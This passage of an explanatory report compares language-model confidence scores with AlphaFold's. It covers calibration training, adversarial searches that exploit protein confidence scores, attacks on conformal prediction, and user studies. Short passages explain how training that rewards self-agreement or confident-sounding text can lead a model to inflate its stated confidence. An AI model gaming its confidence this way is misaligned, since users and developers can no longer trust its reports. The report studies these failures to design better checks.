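If the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, involves no random choice and has an exact gradient. Training reduces the squared error between the score and the measured result, while ordinary reinforcement learning improves the answers. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differed most from the score, such as wrong answers with high scores.

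The researchers compared it with other methods on Qwen3-8B. One of these was a separate confidence head, trained to predict whether the answers of a correctness-trained model were right. These are the results for one training run of each method on mathematics:

| Training and source of the score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 71.7% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
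| Correctness minus Brier penalty, stated confidence | 68.2% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Correctness only, separate confidence head | 70.2% | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.09 | 0.93 |

CREDO was best on every measure. Its accuracy fell to 72.1% without the extra weight for surprising outcomes, so a good confidence score can also help a model learn to answer. On programming problems, CREDO again beat the separate head, with an ECE of 0.05 compared with 0.13.

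CREDO's finer scale is useful for deciding when to decline to answer. On mathematics, it offered 372 possible thresholds, compared with 15 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier penalty. When each model answered only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident, CREDO was right 96% of the time and the other model 91%.

The separate head works much like SimpleFold's confidence module, since it isn't used to train the model to answer. CREDO is closer to AlphaFold 2, in which the confidence loss also helps train the rest of the network.

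Shelmanov and colleagues apply the SimpleFold design to longer text. They freeze the language model and train a small added network, called an uncertainty head, on labelled claims. The network scores each claim separately, much as AlphaFold scores each residue.

### How the labels differ from AlphaFold's

A confidence head can only be as good as the labels it learns from. AlphaFold's head learns from a measured lDDT for every residue. Each attempt at a mathematics problem provides only one label, "right" or "wrong".

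A single right-or-wrong result is a noisy measure of the probability that an answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong 30% of the time. Both CREDO and CalibSFT reduce this noise by mixing each result with the success rate over several attempts at the same question. With CREDO's settings, mixing cuts the variance of the training target to about a third. The drawback is that it also pulls the scores for right and wrong answers to the same question closer together.

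In mathematics and programming, a program can check answers reliably. Factual questions need a rougher check, and the trained confidence estimates the chance that an answer passes it, which can differ from the chance that the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer on HotpotQA, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted trivia answers that shared enough words with the reference, and Li and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the HotpotQA answers.

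Claims in ordinary prose are harder still, because a person or another model has to judge each one. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. In a group of claims of which 20% are true, it will accept

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10% = 27%.

A head that fits these labels perfectly will give such claims 27% confidence. It would appear perfectly calibrated when tested against the same judge, so detecting the error would require better labels.

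### Training confidence for long answers

LoVeC, a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to state a confidence for each sentence of a long answer. Tan and colleagues describe the reward as a logarithmic score that depends on the stated confidence and on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. The model therefore gets feedback on each sentence, as AlphaFold's confidence head gets feedback on each residue.

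Rewarding sentences this way can also affect what the model writes. A model that states the correct probability has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.06 for a sentence with a 99% chance of being true, and 0.67 for one with a 60% chance. If nothing else in the reward favoured informative text, the model would score best by writing only obvious things. Developers can prevent this by holding the text fixed while they train the confidence, or by also rewarding useful content.

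### Which approach works better?

Five of these studies compared trained stated confidence with a separately trained score. In Damani and colleagues' study, the separate score came from a second language model of the same size. Bani-Harouni and colleagues and Li and colleagues used small classifiers that read the model's activations, Lee and Lee used an external estimator, and Fan and colleagues used the confidence head described above. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

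| Study and training questions | Familiar: stated | Familiar: separate | Unfamiliar: stated | Unfamiliar: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.68, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.24 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.33 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia (unfamiliar: medicine) | 0.86, 0.02 | 0.82, 0.02 | 0.66, 0.11 | 0.55, 0.21 |
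| Li and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.74, 0.04 | 0.74, 0.06 | 0.66, 0.13 | 0.64, 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | 0.83, 0.15 | 0.83, 0.20 | 0.69, 0.17 | 0.57, 0.24 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.84, 0.17 | 0.90, 0.11 | not compared | not compared |

Stated confidence had the higher AUROC and the lower ECE in every comparison on unfamiliar questions, but neither approach is consistently better on familiar ones. The training that improved stated confidence sometimes changed the answers too, so the differences in the table are not all due to the scores. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia test, for example, 63% of the answers scored by one method were correct, compared with 59% for the other.

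The advantage on unfamiliar questions may come largely from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model had to skip the analysis, its Brier score on unfamiliar questions worsened from 0.21 to 0.26, close to the separate classifier's 0.27. Writing out possible mistakes may produce information about a new kind of question that a classifier trained on old kinds misses.

If so, a developer could combine the two approaches by having the model write an analysis and then taking the score from the network, as CREDO does. After training on programming problems, CREDO had an ECE of 0.12 on mathematics, compared with 0.17 for stated confidence trained with the Brier penalty. This is the best evidence so far that a score taken from the network can carry over to a new subject, but it comes from one study of two fields where programs can check the answers.

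None of these studies compares stated confidence with a separate head on individual claims in long answers, so they can't show whether LoVeC or uncertainty heads would serve an assistant's users better. The models trained in these studies had at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may be better calibrated before such training, as some were on ConfidenceBench, which would leave less for either approach to improve.

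## Can confidence scores be gamed?

A confidence score that is accurate on ordinary cases can become misleading once someone searches for outputs that score highly, even if nobody means to cheat. Protein design is the clearest example, because a laboratory can make the high-scoring proteins and test whether they work.

### A search for sequences that AlphaFold 2 scores highly

In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) designed proteins whose identical chains fit together symmetrically. They started from a random sequence of 65 to 130 residues, gave AlphaFold 2 one or more copies of it, and scored the prediction on pLDDT, pTM and symmetry. A program then changed the sequence, scored it again and favoured changes that raised the score. The search usually settled on a well-defined structure within a few hundred steps.

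The researchers chose 150 designs with a pLDDT above 70 and a pTM above 0.7 and produced them in bacteria. Almost none were soluble, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the intended number of chains and the intended mix of helices and strands.

The researchers suspected that the search had exploited errors in AlphaFold 2, so they kept the backbones and discarded the sequences. They used ProteinMPNN, a model that generates sequences to fit a given backbone, to produce 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone, and checked them with AlphaFold 2. The bacteria produced 71 of the 96 redesigned proteins at high levels, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre. At least 21 had the right number of chains in the strictest test. The team solved crystal structures for seven, which matched the designs with a median error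 of 0.6 Å. The search had therefore produced workable backbones with bad sequences.

RoseTTAFold, a different structure predictor, did not confidently predict the structures of most of the original sequences, but it successfully predicted almost all the new ones. Running it before anyone made a protein would have flagged most of the failures.

The experiment changed both the model that generated the sequences and the number of sequences AlphaFold 2 evaluated per backbone, from hundreds to dozens, so the results don't show how much the smaller number of checks helped. Designs that nobody optimised against AlphaFold are also often insoluble, but 44% of those in Garcia and colleagues' collection succeeded, compared with almost none here.

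### Why a search finds a score's mistakes

Some disappointing results need no search to explain them. Suppose a filter passes 90% of good candidates and 2% of bad ones. If half of all candidates are good, 98% of those that pass are good. If only one in a hundred is good, the share falls to

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 31%.

The filter's error rate is the same in both cases, but the second batch contains far more bad candidates, so more of them pass. Such low success rates are realistic. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts the success rate of earlier binder design below 1%, and for some targets below 0.01%. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* found that checking designs with AlphaFold 2 or RoseTTAFold raised the success rate nearly 10-fold. If the rate started at 1%, about nine in ten designs would still fail. A designer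 can correct for this effect by testing a sample of the designs that pass the filter and using the success rate of that sample.

A search causes a different problem by raising the rate at which bad candidates pass. Suppose a program tries one bad candidate after another, each with a 2% chance of passing. The chance that at least one has passed is 38% after 24 tries, 62% after 48 and 98% after 200. A real search can get a bad candidate through sooner, because it builds on changes that have already raised the score. This is why Wicky and colleagues considered dozens of checks much safer than hundreds.

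AlphaFold 2's training data also did little to make its confidence head give low scores to strange sequences that no cell could produce. But a design doesn't fail just because it is unlike natural proteins. The redesigned proteins were also very different from natural ones, and many worked.

### BindCraft: optimising through AlphaFold 2 with safeguards

BindCraft, a program that designs binders, also optimises sequences through AlphaFold 2, with much better results. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues report experimental success rates of 10% to 100% in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*. BindCraft's developers recall in *Behind the Paper* that 7 of the 9 designs in their first laboratory test bound PD-L1, a protein on human cells that restrains the immune system.

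*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (Prihoda, Ancona and colleagues, 2026) describes how BindCraft works. BindCraft starts from a random sequence and follows gradients through AlphaFold-Multimer to raise the confidence scores and the number of contacts with the target. It uses several trained versions of the network at once, which makes it harder to exploit an error that only one of them has. A version of ProteinMPNN trained for soluble proteins then replaces the residues outside the interface, and the single-chain version of AlphaFold 2, which was not trained on complexes, predicts the structure again. BindCraft rejects designs with poor confidence scores, too few contacts with the target or a binder that has moved too far from its intended position. It also filters designs by physical measures, such as the estimated binding energy.

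Only the interface keeps the residues from the optimisation. The rest of the sequence, which also affects whether the protein dissolves, comes from a model that does not optimise for AlphaFold's score. The final check is only partly independent because the two versions of AlphaFold 2 have similar architectures and overlapping training data.

A method can look better on a computer than it is if it uses similar models to optimise and to filter. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* mentions this as a possible reason for the strong results of methods like BindCraft. But this can't explain binding in a laboratory, and outside users have confirmed that BindCraft can work. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* tested it on short peptides, which it wasn't built to design. BindCraft produced binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein,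 WDR5, but the researchers detected no binding for peptides aimed at the interface between PD-1 and PD-L1.

Confidence scores also remained informative after optimisation in the designs that Claude models made for Shanehsazzadeh. Most of these designs went through one or more rounds of optimisation on a computer, and soluble ProteinMPNN generated the sequences for 1,133 of the 1,315 in the analysis. Of the designs that Claude ranked first for each target, largely by confidence score, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all designs.

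### Inputs that AlphaFold scores wrongly

Researchers have also looked for AlphaFold's errors by changing the sequences of known proteins. In *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered up to five residues in each of 111 proteins connected with COVID-19, allowing only substitutions that are fairly common in evolution. They tried 20 random variants of each protein and kept the one whose predicted structure differed most from the original prediction. The root-mean-square distance between matching atoms in the two predictions averaged about 15 Å.

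Altering the residues hardly changed AlphaFold 2's confidence. For the human protein syntaxin-17, the predictions before and after differed by 22 Å, but the average pLDDT only rose from 69.2 to 69.3. The altered residues scored about 96.5 both times.

This is weaker evidence against pLDDT than it seems, because the distances come from overlaying whole chains and so include movements of domains and loose ends, which pLDDT mostly doesn't measure. The study also compares predictions only with each other, so it can't show which were wrong.

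AlphaFold 3 can instead remain confident after changes meant to disrupt a protein's structure. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made such changes to 200 proteins, for example by replacing small, water-repelling residues with large, water-loving ones. With 40% of the residues changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the original fold for single chains. With 20% changed, its average ranking score, which combines pTM and ipTM with a penalty for clashing atoms, was 0.62. People commonly treat scores above 0.6 as high confidence.

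Nobody made these mutants, so some may fold normally, but it is unlikely that most would after so much damage. AlphaFold 3 may respond so little to the mutations because it also receives the sequences of related proteins, which still indicate the original fold. Its ranking score was also higher when its training data contained a protein with a similar structure (correlation 0.39), so the score may partly measure how familiar a structure is. If a predictor barely responds to harmful changes, a design program that relies on it can accept sequences that would not fold.

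ESMFold, which doesn't use related sequences, responded much more strongly to the substitutions, and Feldman and colleagues recommend it as a cross-check. Newer versions of AlphaFold can also avoid some errors of older ones. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* found such an error in unoptimised sequences made of perfect repeats.

### Attacks on conformal prediction

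An attacker who alters a new case to fool the model breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes. In the earlier example with 99 calibration questions, the prediction set contained every option with a probability of at least 15%. If a small change to the input lowers the correct option's probability from 20% to 14%, the set no longer contains that option. An attacker who can do this to every question can push coverage far below 90%.

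The usual defence is to allow for the worst change an attacker could make. Suppose the method normally includes every option with a probability of at least 15%, and no permitted alteration can move an option's probability by more than 10 percentage points. The defence lowers the threshold to 5%. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that the larger set for the altered input then contains everything in the ordinary set for the original input, so the original guarantee still holds. But if a question's options have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set grows from two options to three, and it would contain all four if the attacker could move probabilities by 11 points.

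The hard part is proving a limit on how far the score can move. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages their scores, so that the average changes only gradually as the input changes. Once this average is mathematically transformed, altering the input by ε can raise it by at most ε/σ, where σ is the amount of noise, so the method raises the threshold by ε/σ.

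Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in the original version of this method. Its proof used the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can only average a finite number of copies. For scores between 0 and 1, their correction allows for an error of

√(−ln β / 2*N*),

where *N* is the number of copies and β is the accepted chance that the true error is larger. With 256 copies and β at 0.1%, the allowance is 0.12. Reducing it to 0.02 would take more than 8,000 copies of every input.

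These allowances can make the sets useless. In tests on three collections of images, the corrected method gave sets containing every possible label. Yan and colleagues changed how the method scores labels and trained the model for the task, which made the sets up to 4, 5 and 17 times smaller on the three collections. Even without the correction, the original method averaged about 30 labels per set on a collection with 100 categories and 60 on ImageNet, which has 1,000, according to *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023).

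Later work has reduced some of these drawbacks. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) calculates limits on the network's output directly instead of using noise, which also lets the method cover numerical predictions. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses only one noisy copy of each input. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that training the model on attacked inputs also made the sets smaller.

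All these guarantees require a limit on the attack, such as a maximum change to an image's pixels. Text has no equally natural limit, because a user can replace every word of a question and still ask the same thing.

People can also lose the guaranteed coverage by choosing cases after seeing the prediction sets. Suppose that 40 of 100 sets contain all four options and so can't be wrong. If overall coverage is 90%, all ten misses are among the other 60 sets. A user who ignores the 40 uninformative sets therefore gets only 83% coverage, even though coverage across all 100 is still the promised 90%.

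A similar problem arises if an assistant writes ten answers and shows the one with the highest score, but the developer calibrated the filter on single answers. The developer can fix this by generating ten answers for each calibration question and calibrating on the one with the highest score. The calibration cases and the new case are then exchangeable again.

### Rewarding a language model for confidence

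If a developer rewarded a language model for stating high confidence, the model could earn the maximum reward by writing 100% every time. A developer could more plausibly reward agreement among the model's own answers, which requires no labelled data. This can improve accuracy, but the score then no longer indicates which answers are likely to be correct.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer in 80% of its attempts. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts and the right one in the rest. Its overall accuracy is 68%. Agreement, the share of attempts that give the most common answer, separates the two groups, since it is 80% where that answer is right and 60% where it is wrong.

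If training rewards each attempt for matching the most common answer, the model learns to give that answer every time. Accuracy rises to 70%, but agreement is now 100% on every question, including the 30 the model always gets wrong. Anyone who measured only accuracy would see an improvement.

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence with the Brier penalty described earlier, as long as they keep it small enough that a model can't increase its reward by making deliberate errors.

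### Picking the most confident answer

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, generate many answers to a question and show the user the most confident one. This works only if the score can rank different answers to the same question. A good AUROC doesn't ensure that, because researchers usually measure it across questions, and a score can do well just by being lower on hard questions than on easy ones. Kim and Kang found that models' stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones when the models rated answers they were given, which suggests that this weakness is real.

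The problem is worst on hard questions. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a question are right, and the model gives very high confidence to 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the answers with very high confidence,

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 24%

are right. Choosing one of these makes a correct answer nearly five times as likely as choosing at random. But the user sees only an answer with very high confidence, and three times out of four it is wrong.

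### How wording and pressure change the stated number

A user can change a language model's confidence without changing the evidence, either through the suggestibility effect described earlier or by rewording the prompt. If the confidence starts at the true probability, a shift worsens the expected Brier score by the square of its size. Moving from a correct 40% to 50% adds 0.01 to the score, and moving to 80% adds 0.16. Near a threshold, even a small shift can change whether the model answers. If it should answer only above 75%, a shift from 70% to 80% makes it answer when it should decline.

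When a user objects to an answer, the model's confidence should sometimes fall, because the objection can be evidence. Suppose the model is 70% confident, and users object to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is

(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 32%.

If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, a model that is 70% confident should stay at 70% after an objection. Repeating the same objection more forcefully adds no evidence, so it shouldn't lower the model's confidence further. To test for pressure, a researcher could make the same objections to right and wrong answers and measure how far the model's confidence moves, since any change would then be due to pressure.

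### Who can change each score

AlphaFold's training rewards accurate pLDDTs rather than high ones, so the pressure to inflate them comes from people who choose or alter its inputs. A language model states its confidence in the same text as its answer, so any training that favours confident-sounding text can directly raise the confidence it states.

| Score | Developer or designer | User | Model |
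|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's scores | Can search for sequences that score highly | Can alter the sequence or remove parts of it | Has no training incentive to raise them |
| Conformal sets and filters | Chooses the calibration cases and how to label them | Can submit unusual inputs or rely only on some results | Can exploit the underlying score if training rewards it |
| Stated confidence | Can change it through training and instructions | Can change it through wording and pressure | Writes the number itself, so rewards for its text can inflate it |
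| Separate confidence head | Chooses the labels and can select outputs by score | Can influence it through the input | Can learn to produce overrated answers if training rewards high scores |

### Defences

One defence is to check candidates with a second filter that was not used in the search. Suppose each filter passes 90% of good candidates and 2% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one candidate in a hundred is good, requiring candidates to pass both filters instead of one raises the share of good ones among those that pass from 31% to 95%. If the filters make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Structure predictors are trained on many of the same proteins, so the real benefit is somewhere in between.

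Shanehsazzadeh tested this by scoring the finished designs again with seven predictors that Claude had not used to rank them. Together they had an average precision of 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the three that Claude had used. Part of this modest improvement may come from using more predictors. A second set of predictors also stops being an independent check once designers start optimising for its scores.

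Designers can also limit the optimisation, by making fewer checks or by having another model rewrite part of the result. Both BindCraft and the protein redesign work by Wicky and colleagues combine such limits with further checks, so their success can't be credited to one safeguard.

The most reliable defence is to test the outputs that the search selected. Claude's 90 designs for MBP scored well, but none bound. If the designs were independent, 90 failures would put the true success rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Even 30 failures in 30 tests would put it below 10%, so a small laboratory test can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the scores. Developers can use the results to recalibrate the score, but designers who then search for high scores on the new version will need to test the top-scoring designs again.

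## Could an assistant's confidence be as well grounded as AlphaFold's?

An assistant's confidence could be as well grounded as AlphaFold's for some of what it writes. A developer can run a program, check a proof or wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and then fit confidence scores to the results. Much advice has no outcome that everyone would accept as a test, so developers have nothing to fit a score to.

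| | AlphaFold | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | One residue, or one atom in AlphaFold 3 | A claim, a sentence or a whole answer |
| Standard of truth | An experimental structure | A test, a proof, a document or a later event, and sometimes nothing |
| Error measure | lDDT, from 0 to 100 | Usually right or wrong, often by the judgement of a person or another model |
| Labelled cases | About 230,000 structures, many with hundreds of residues | Plentiful in mathematics and code, expensive for prose, missing for much advice |
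| Range of inputs | Molecules, mostly proteins | Anything a user can type |
| Use of the score | Deciding which parts of a structure to rely on or test | Deciding whether to accept a claim or check it |

### Which gaps can developers close?

Developers can already have a model split an answer into claims, as conformal filters do, but the scores depend on how the answer is split. "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" could count as one claim or two. If each half has a 90% chance of being right and the halves are independent, the whole sentence has an 81% chance. A developer therefore has to choose a splitting rule before collecting labels and then keep to it.

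Code, mathematics and dated forecasts come closest to AlphaFold's situation, because their answers can be checked against something outside the model. But tests can miss a bug, and a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A forecast must specify the event and the date, and it provides only one label, perhaps a year later. Developers can't avoid the wait by using old questions if the model's training data contain the answers.

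Nobody can close this gap for a question such as whether rent control is a good policy, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the answer. An assistant can answer related factual questions, such as what happened to rents in one city or what share of economists support the policy, but a confidence score for those answers would not apply to whether the policy is good.

The lDDT also gives partial credit, whereas a right-or-wrong label treats a date off by a day the same as one off by a century. A developer could train a score to predict the size of the error in dates and quantities, and the assistant could then report a range, but explanations and arguments have no comparable scale for error.

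Developers can buy more labels wherever experts agree on them, but they would need many. Checking that claims scored at 95% are right 95% of the time, to within 2 percentage points, takes about 460 independent labelled claims. Doing this separately for 50 subjects takes about 23,000, and that tests only one level of confidence.

Assistants receive a wider range of inputs than AlphaFold, and this gap is the hardest to close completely. A developer can get around it by showing confidence scores only for the kinds of question on which the assistant has been tested. The assistant then has to identify which kind of question it has been given, and the developer has to test that step too.

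### An answer with four kinds of claim

Suppose someone who owes £200,000 over 25 years is choosing between a mortgage fixed at 4.5% for five years and a variable one that currently charges 5%. An assistant's answer contains a calculation, a looked-up fact, a forecast and a recommendation:

| Claim | What could ground a score | What to report if nothing can |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed mortgage costs £1,112 a month | The error rate on similar questions, with a program checking the results | The formula and the inputs |
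| The lender charges 3% for early repayment of the fixed mortgage | The error rate on similar lookups, checked against lenders' documents | The passage, a link and its date |
| The central bank's interest rate will be lower in a year | The results of many earlier forecasts of the same kind | How often the rate has fallen over a year in the past |
| The borrower should choose the variable mortgage | Nothing, for the recommendation as a whole | The conditions under which each choice is better |

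If the assistant runs a program, the arithmetic will almost certainly be right. The remaining risk is that it has misinterpreted the question. If the borrower wanted an interest-only mortgage, for example, the payment would be £750. The labelled cases should therefore start from users' questions, not from sums that someone has already set up.

A looked-up fact can match its source and still be wrong for the user. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A test of lookups should therefore also check that the fact is current and applies where the user is.

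If 140 of the last 200 forecasts an assistant made with 70% confidence came true, that is good evidence that its 70% scores are accurate. The evidence would be much weaker if all 200 forecasts were about interest rates in the same year, because one surprise could make most of them wrong.

Part of the recommendation can be stated as a forecast, such as "The variable mortgage will cost less over the next five years," which can eventually be checked against the lender's rates. There is no such check for how much the borrower values predictable payments. User satisfaction would be a poor substitute, since training on it would reward persuasive recommendations. The assistant should instead explain that fixing is safer for someone who couldn't afford higher payments, while the variable mortgage may suit someone who expects to repay early.

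### When every claim is right but the inference fails

The recommendation could be bad even if the calculation, the fact and the forecast were all right. Suppose the central bank cuts its rate by a quarter of a point, as forecast, and the lender passes the cut on. The variable rate is then 4.75%, which is still more than 4.5%, so the forecast wasn't a good enough reason to choose the variable mortgage.

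AlphaFold can likewise predict two domains correctly but misplace them relative to each other, which is why it reports PAE as well as pLDDT. An assistant would also need to score each inference by how likely its conclusion is to be true if the claims behind it are true.

Scores for separate claims don't determine the chance that all of them are right. For ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, that chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all ten come from one source and are right or wrong together, it is 95%. If no two are ever wrong at once, their 5% chances of error add up to 50%, so the chance that all ten are right is only 50%.

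For text, the closest counterpart to the PAE is the probability that one claim is right if another is. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of having found the right mortgage on the lender's website. If it has, its figure for the repayment charge is 95% likely to be right, and if it hasn't, 10%. Overall, the figure has a 78% chance of being right, and the chance that both claims are right is 76%. Multiplying 80% by 78%, as if the claims were independent, would put the second chance at 62%. From the conditional scores, the user can also see that the name of the mortgage should be checked first.

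Grounding such scores takes far more labels. An experimental structure provides the true relative position of every pair of its residues. But an answer with 20 claims has 380 ordered pairs of claims, and a person or another model would have to judge the ones that matter. Formal mathematics is the exception, because a proof checker tests each inference automatically.

### Three views of where reliability comes from

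The philosopher Charles Rathkopf argues in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that any model generating complex outputs will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. A protein 100 amino acids long, for example, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and no training set can provide much information about most of them. The workflow around the model therefore has to provide the reliability, by filtering outputs or warning users about them.

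His second example, after AlphaFold 3, is SEEDS, a model that takes a few conventional weather forecasts and generates many more. SEEDS's developers couldn't rule out forecasts whose temperatures and pressures are plausible separately but physically impossible together. But a typical set has 512 forecasts, so a few bad ones hardly change the probability of rain, provided their errors aren't strongly correlated. The developers also corrected the probabilities for bias and tested them against weather data held out from training.

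Rathkopf thinks such workflows are possible only where scientists already know a lot about the subject. Biologists knew how disordered regions behave, so they could recognise false structure in them. Scientists need this knowledge even when a model has a good track record, because they have to judge whether future cases will resemble the tested ones. He doesn't discuss assistants, but his argument suggests that developers should test the whole system, including its search tools and calculators, instead of the language model alone. It also suggests that an assistant can be reliable about mortgage payments without being reliable about rent control.

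In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that language is the wrong medium for decisions such as pricing insurance or choosing which patients to treat first. In their view, a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. They would train a different model on the original records, make every output traceable to those records, and use a language model only to interpret questions and explain results. They cite AlphaFold as one precedent because it learned from sequences and structures rather than from papers about proteins.

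They also prove that no model, however large, can recover information that a description leaves out. If a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about which of *m* answers is right, the chance of error is at least

(η − 1) / log₂(*m* − 1).

Suppose a report describes an insurer's losses only as "adverse", which leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about which of 17 ranges the losses fall in. A model given only the report will choose the wrong range at least half the time, because (3 − 1)/log₂ 16 = 0.5.

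This proof limits a model's accuracy but not its calibration. Three bits is the uncertainty in a choice among eight equally likely ranges. A model that picked one of the eight and stated 12.5% confidence would usually be wrong, but it would be perfectly calibrated. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that developers can calibrate a language model from outside, using held-out data or conformal prediction, and their own design relies on the same two tools. They therefore make a stronger case about lost information and traceability than about confidence.

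Their main evidence is a network security system in which one model makes the decisions and a language model only writes them up. About 91% of the system's alarms were genuine, the highest share among the detectors compared. But the other detectors were also built on network graphs, so the comparison doesn't show how well a language model would have done. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that develops the kind of system they recommend.

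Researchers who train language models to express confidence can reply that, although a model may begin by imitating how people express confidence, training can then fit its numbers to measured results, as it did for AlphaFold's confidence head. This reply is convincing for questions like those used in training. It is weaker for unfamiliar questions, where the trained models were less well calibrated, and it doesn't apply where there is no outcome to learn from.

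The three views conflict less than they seem. A trained score can be one of the checks in Rathkopf's workflow, and a good workflow would include looking up the repayment charge in the lender's own records, as Vandeventer and colleagues would want. The main disagreement is over how far calibration learned on some questions will carry over to others, and experiments can settle that one subject at a time.

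### How people respond to confidence scores

Even a well-grounded score helps only if people understand it and act on it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who use AI and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

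The researchers then showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it 3.62. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount. When participants learned whether the answer was right, trust fell more on average among those who had seen high confidence.

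Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prefer cautious scores. That might protect trust, but lowering a calibrated score would make it less accurate. The experiment also can't show whether accurate scores help, because the researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers and didn't measure decisions.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did measure decisions. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word:

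| Scores shown | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step, the closest of these to PAE, made people check less, so that they clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Participants may have felt that the diagram of steps was a substitute for checking the answers themselves.

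This result shows a risk that a detailed display of confidence scores will discourage checking, even if nobody has shown that the scores are accurate. It doesn't test grounded confidence, because the scores for answers and steps began as numbers that the model stated, the scores for words came from token probabilities, and the researchers didn't select any of them for accuracy.

Other experiments find that people make limited use of information about an AI's reliability. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37% to only 50%, and explanations added nothing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*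 (2026), however, participants were surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy. People can also learn to correct a score that is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right, and after each of 50 trials they were told whether it was. The share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident.

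When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned to use the scores well. Real use is harder than the experiment's easier conditions, where the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and the same correction worked on every trial. An assistant's users seldom find out as quickly as the participants did whether an answer was right, and its overconfidence can vary by subject.

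### What assistants show users now

OpenAI and Google mostly direct users to sources instead of giving them a confidence score. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that "Confidence isn't reliability" and recommends web search for current facts and a code tool for calculations. These tools let the user check an answer, but they don't estimate how likely it is to be right.

Any uncertainty users see is therefore mostly in the wording. OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways its models should limit the harm from errors. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company is also training models to recognise when they can't give a dependable answer and to say so.

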